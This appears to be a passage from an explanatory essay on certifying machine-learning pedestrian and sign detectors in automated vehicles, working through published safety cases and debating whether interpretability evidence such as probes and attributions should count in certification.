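None of the listed requirements mentions a probe, an attribution or a hidden feature. A pedestrian detector that depends on painted stripes arguably has an unintended property, so an assessor could ask for evidence about that dependence. The developer could answer with a probe or an intervention, but also with ordinary tests on unmarked roads. Hawkins notes that the example omits some of the specification's requirements, so the full specification could include a more specific one.

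ISO's August 2024 draft includes a discussion of "safety-related properties of AI systems" and an example safety argument, both in informative annexes. BSI's *Information technology artificial intelligence objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* gives guidance on explanation methods, but for AI in general.

Independence has a firmer place in certification, but only in the sense of separate failure. Under ISO 26262, a requirement can be split between two channels if they fail independently of each other. This rule does not cover the independence of features within a network.

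UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover. It sets no pass mark for a detector and largely lets the developer choose the evidence.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

Under UN and EU rules, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. The authority examines the maker's safety documents and tests the car. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also involves an audit of how the maker manages safety, and requires the maker to report on the vehicles once they are in use. A maker could describe learned features in its documents, but the tests assess the vehicle's behaviour.

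In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The agency can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking sets track tests with pedestrian dummies, by day and at night, and a car passes or fails based on how it brakes. Questions about why a network failed are therefore more likely to come up after cars are sold than before, in investigations such as the one into Waymo and school buses.

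### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins's example is a camera-based detector of traffic signs for British roads. It is an illustration and not a product in service. From an allowed number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, Hawkins derives three requirements for the component:

1. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
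2. Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
3. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures can be interpreted only together with the software that combines successive frames. At ten frames per second, an error in 1% of frames would mean a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The 95% figure is also ambiguous. A detector could reach it by missing one frame in 20 of every sign, which is harmless, but it could also reach it by never detecting one sign in 20, which is unsafe.

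Hawkins then converts the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. The developer has to justify the conversion, because two detectors with the same score can have different mixtures of errors.

The detector must reach 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, or roughly 1,200 per class, so it is too small to include even one real image of each sign in every combination, unless many combinations are impossible. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

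The images come from Germany. Hawkins removes signs that do not exist in Britain and checks that the camera is comparable, but the example checks do not mention that Germans drive on the right. Most signs stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain, so a network trained on these images could have learned to rely on signs being on the right. An engineer could check this with a simple test of feature importance, moving a sign from one side of an image to the other and comparing the network's scores.

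A separate team prepares the verification images, and the chosen network scores above 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver but gives no human score for comparison. The finished argument contains no evidence about hidden features, even though the developers start from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. The developers could have used probes to check which of the truck network's features remained after retraining.

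### From a crossing to a list of data requirements

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) work through a case much like the pedestrian example in the first section. They start with the requirement that the vehicle must stop if someone is crossing. From this they derive that the detector must identify people on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, miss each person in at most one frame in five, and locate each person to within 50 centimetres.

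The 50 metres depends on how hard the car brakes. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car is travelling at 60 km/h and brakes fairly hard, losing 20 km/h per second. It then needs 25 metres to stop, which leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to recognise the pedestrian and respond. At a gentler 2 metres per second squared, braking alone would take 69 metres, so the detector would have to work at a greater distance.

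They then write fourteen requirements for the data. The images must show British types of crossing, for instance, and a sufficient range of pedestrians, weather, distances and obstructions. They check JAAD, a public dataset of street video from North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements and find many gaps. JAAD has no pelican crossings (a British type with signals), no fog, no one running and no people with disabilities. Most of the pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres.

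The research network trained on JAAD did poorly on pedestrians who appeared small in the image. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of people missed over a range of false-alarm rates, was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. The requirement may cover pedestrians who appear even smaller. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, an adult 50 metres away is about 38 pixels tall.

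This shows how much we can learn from a clear chain of requirements without looking inside the network. But Gauerhof and colleagues simplify the case by assuming that people cross only at the crossing. Under that assumption, a detector that needed painted stripes to recognise a person could meet every requirement, and its test results would become misleading once the case had to cover people crossing elsewhere.

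### From missed frames to crashes

A certifier also needs to know what a detector's miss rate means for the vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give a template for this part of the safety case. For each dangerous situation it multiplies three probabilities:

P(crash) ≤ P(situation) × P(dangerous misses | situation) × P(crash | dangerous misses).

In one example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its detector is PointPillars, a research network for lidar, tested on a public dataset from Karlsruhe, Germany.

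1. They assume one such approach every 500 metres.
2. Simulation showed that a break in braking of 0.48 seconds could cause a crash. At ten frames per second that is five frames. The tracker remembers a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55.
3. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. After adding a margin for sampling error, they use 6.7% and 11.0%.
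4. If each frame is an independent trial with miss rate p, the chance of 14 or more misses is Σ C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55. This comes to about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones.
5. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, the result is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. They assume that every one of these ends in a crash.

Salay and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, which is equivalent to one crash per 5,000 kilometres if there is an approach every 500 metres. The bound rests on cautious assumptions, and nearly 90% of it comes from crowded scenes, for which they had only 67 frames and about three misses. More data might lower it considerably.

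The calculation's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is of a kind the detector always misses. The measured miss rate rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but at least one approach in 1,000 now ends in a crash, which is ten times the calculated bound.

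Evidence about features could suggest which vehicles those are. If interventions showed that the detector depended on a tall, flat rear surface, the tester would know to try low trailers. Retraining is also easier to handle with the template than with an inventory of hidden features, because the template's structure and test data stay the same and only the frame-level figures have to be measured again.

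### A complete safety case in a simulator

Developers rarely publish a full safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method with six stages and 34 pieces of evidence, from safety requirements to tests of the finished system.

When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera network checks whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly check, compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it is too unfamiliar. If the detection also passes a final plausibility check, the car brakes. The operational design domain is deliberately narrow and covers only a rural road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

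The engineers who tested the detector did not help build it. They used 208,884 images, most of which showed one of three simulated people who did not appear in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
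| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone gave too many false detections. The anomaly check fixed this by removing 307 of them, but it also removed 2,762 correct detections within 80 metres. With the check, the system no longer meets the last requirement as written, that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss. Borg and colleagues report a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%.

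In their breakdown by type of pedestrian, the check raised misses of the woman from 74 to 87 and misses of men from 54 to 2,600 over all distances. The only man in these images was the road worker, whose working clothes may have looked unfamiliar to a network trained on two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, so this is a failure of irrelevance to the decision, and the average miss rate hides it. The failure may matter more than that rate suggests, because SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected.

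In the simulator, SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The test still counts as a pass because the requirement is to start braking.

SMIRK's safety case uses no probes or attributions, and Borg and colleagues say that its networks do not explain their outputs. Tests with simple geometric shapes still revealed something about what the detector had learned. It could not tell the shapes from pedestrians until the team added images of cylinders to the training data. Its world had contained almost nothing besides pedestrians, so "something standing by the road" had been a good enough feature for identifying a person. Listing every object that might expose the same shortcut on a real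 street would have been much harder than testing with a few shapes.

### Evidence against a test result

Evidence about features can also weaken an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper from Bosch and the University of York, mark six points in a safety case where an assessor should ask for further support:

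1. The assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the vehicle are valid.
2. The performance required of the network is enough to keep the vehicle safe.
3. The choice of model and training process is suitable.
4. The training data are sufficient.
5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The test results justify the claim about performance.

The case study concerns the fifth and sixth points. Suppose a developer claims that a network detects partly hidden pedestrians and supports this with a test set that includes some. The claim follows only if those images would expose the network's weaknesses.

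Burton and colleagues trained a small research network, SqueezeNet, on street images and looked for activation maps that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian. They then masked the lower half of every detected person in 383 images from Munich. They counted a map as active if its average value was higher over the lower body than over the whole image. The ten maps they report were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians before masking and 5% to 25% afterwards.

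They conclude that the network is sensitive to particular body parts, and that an overall count of missed hidden pedestrians would not show this. For example, a made-up test set contains 1,000 partly hidden people, 950 with their heads covered and 50 with their legs covered, as when someone stands behind a parked car's bonnet. A detector that finds 98% of the first group but only half of the second still scores 95.6% overall.

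The experiment provides evidence that the network represents legs, but it does not show that detection depends on them. The team picked these maps because they responded to lower bodies, so their response should fall when the legs are masked. In the example image, the network still found a woman whose legs were masked. To show importance, the team would have had to compare detection rates with the legs visible and hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that one detector missed far more people when a hip was hidden, which is closer to the evidence an assessor needs.

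The result is still a good enough reason to ask for a better test set. For that, the assessor needs only a plausible weakness that the existing images would not expose, not proof that the network relies too much on legs.

### One argument for the pedestrian at the crossing

The car in the first section was travelling at 13 metres per second when someone stepped off the kerb 40 metres ahead. If it needs one second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops in about 34 metres. It covers the remaining 6 metres in just under half a second, or about five frames. A short safety argument might run as follows:

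1. The car stops before the crossing if the perception component reports the pedestrian within five frames.
2. In 3,000 independent test approaches the camera channel did so every time, so by the rule of three it misses at most about one pedestrian in 1,000.
3. The result holds for every kind of pedestrian in the operational design domain.
4. The result also holds where the painted stripes are worn or missing.
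5. A lidar channel passed the same test and fails separately, so both channels miss only about one pedestrian in a million.

Evidence about features adds little to steps 1 and 2, which rest on braking tests and a count of misses, but it is relevant to the other three steps.

| Step | Property | Would support the step | Would defeat the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Representation | A probe for "person", trained on people walking, also works for wheelchair users | The probe fails for wheelchair users, and so does the detector |
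| 4 | Importance | Editing out the stripes leaves the pedestrian score near 0.91 | Editing out the stripes lowers it to 0.35 |
| 5 | Independence, as separate failure | The lidar finds the people the camera misses as reliably as it finds anyone else | The lidar misses one in ten of them, so both channels miss one pedestrian in 10,000 |

Evidence that a feature is irrelevant to the decision, or that features are functionally independent, would support step 3. In either case, the tester would have to try fewer combinations of features, such as a wheelchair user in the dark.

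The 3,000 approaches help least with step 3. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the test included about three. Even if the detector found all three, that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a miss rate as high as 63% for wheelchair users. A probe that works for them makes such a high miss rate less likely but does not measure it. A probe that fails may itself be at fault, which is why the table also lists failures of the detector among the evidence needed. Whether the probe works or fails, the assessor should next request more approaches with wheelchair users.

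At step 4, a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If the edited image is realistic and the detector misses the person in it, the tester has found a real failure. Even if the detector succeeds on 50 edited images, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

### Whether certifiers need to look inside

Some engineers and researchers think that certifiers should require evidence about features, mainly because a test set contains few rare scenes and may share the training data's biases. A network can therefore score well while relying on something like painted stripes. Burton and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that every evaluation method has limits and that a convincing case will probably need several methods, including some that examine the network's internals.

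Others would rather certify what the vehicle does. They argue that a developer should measure performance, monitor the vehicle in use and add a second channel, preferably one simple enough to verify. They consider explanations too unreliable to use as evidence in a safety case, given the known failures of attribution methods, and warn that a plausible explanation could make an assessor less careful.

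The first camp can reply that an explanation does not have to be reliable to be useful. It may lead to a fault that millions of ordinary miles would not uncover, and if the suspicion it raises is false, the result is an unnecessary test. The alternatives also have gaps. SMIRK's anomaly check, a monitor, caused most of the system's misses at close range. Redundancy depends on components failing separately, which takes millions of trials to establish directly, and a sufficiently rare dangerous scene barely shows up in a fleet's crash record.

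The second camp's best answer is that the tests are the useful part of this work. Engineers suspected that detectors might rely on stripes, legs or clothing before using any sparse autoencoder, and they can check each suspicion by editing an image or testing with a person in a reflective jacket. The time spent interpreting a network could go into more of these tests. Nobody has used hidden features to calculate a miss rate or a joint failure rate, which are the numbers a safety case needs. If a simple lidar detector can be trusted to stop the car for any solid obstacle, the certifier may not need to understand the camera network to assess the risk of collisions.

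Both positions accept interventions on the image, which test feature importance and performance at the same time. They disagree about hidden features. Supporters of the first position have a good case for using evidence about hidden features to choose tests, but a poor case for accepting it in place of tests. A developer who argued that fewer wheelchair trials were needed because a probe had found a clean "person" direction would be relying on the least reliable part of the method.

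Researchers could measure how much hidden features help in choosing tests. They could give two groups of assessors the same detector, with several planted faults, and the same number of working hours. Both groups would have test images, but only one would also have probes, dictionaries and attributions. If that group found more of the faults, certifiers would have a reason to ask for such evidence. Otherwise, the hours would be better spent on road or simulator testing.
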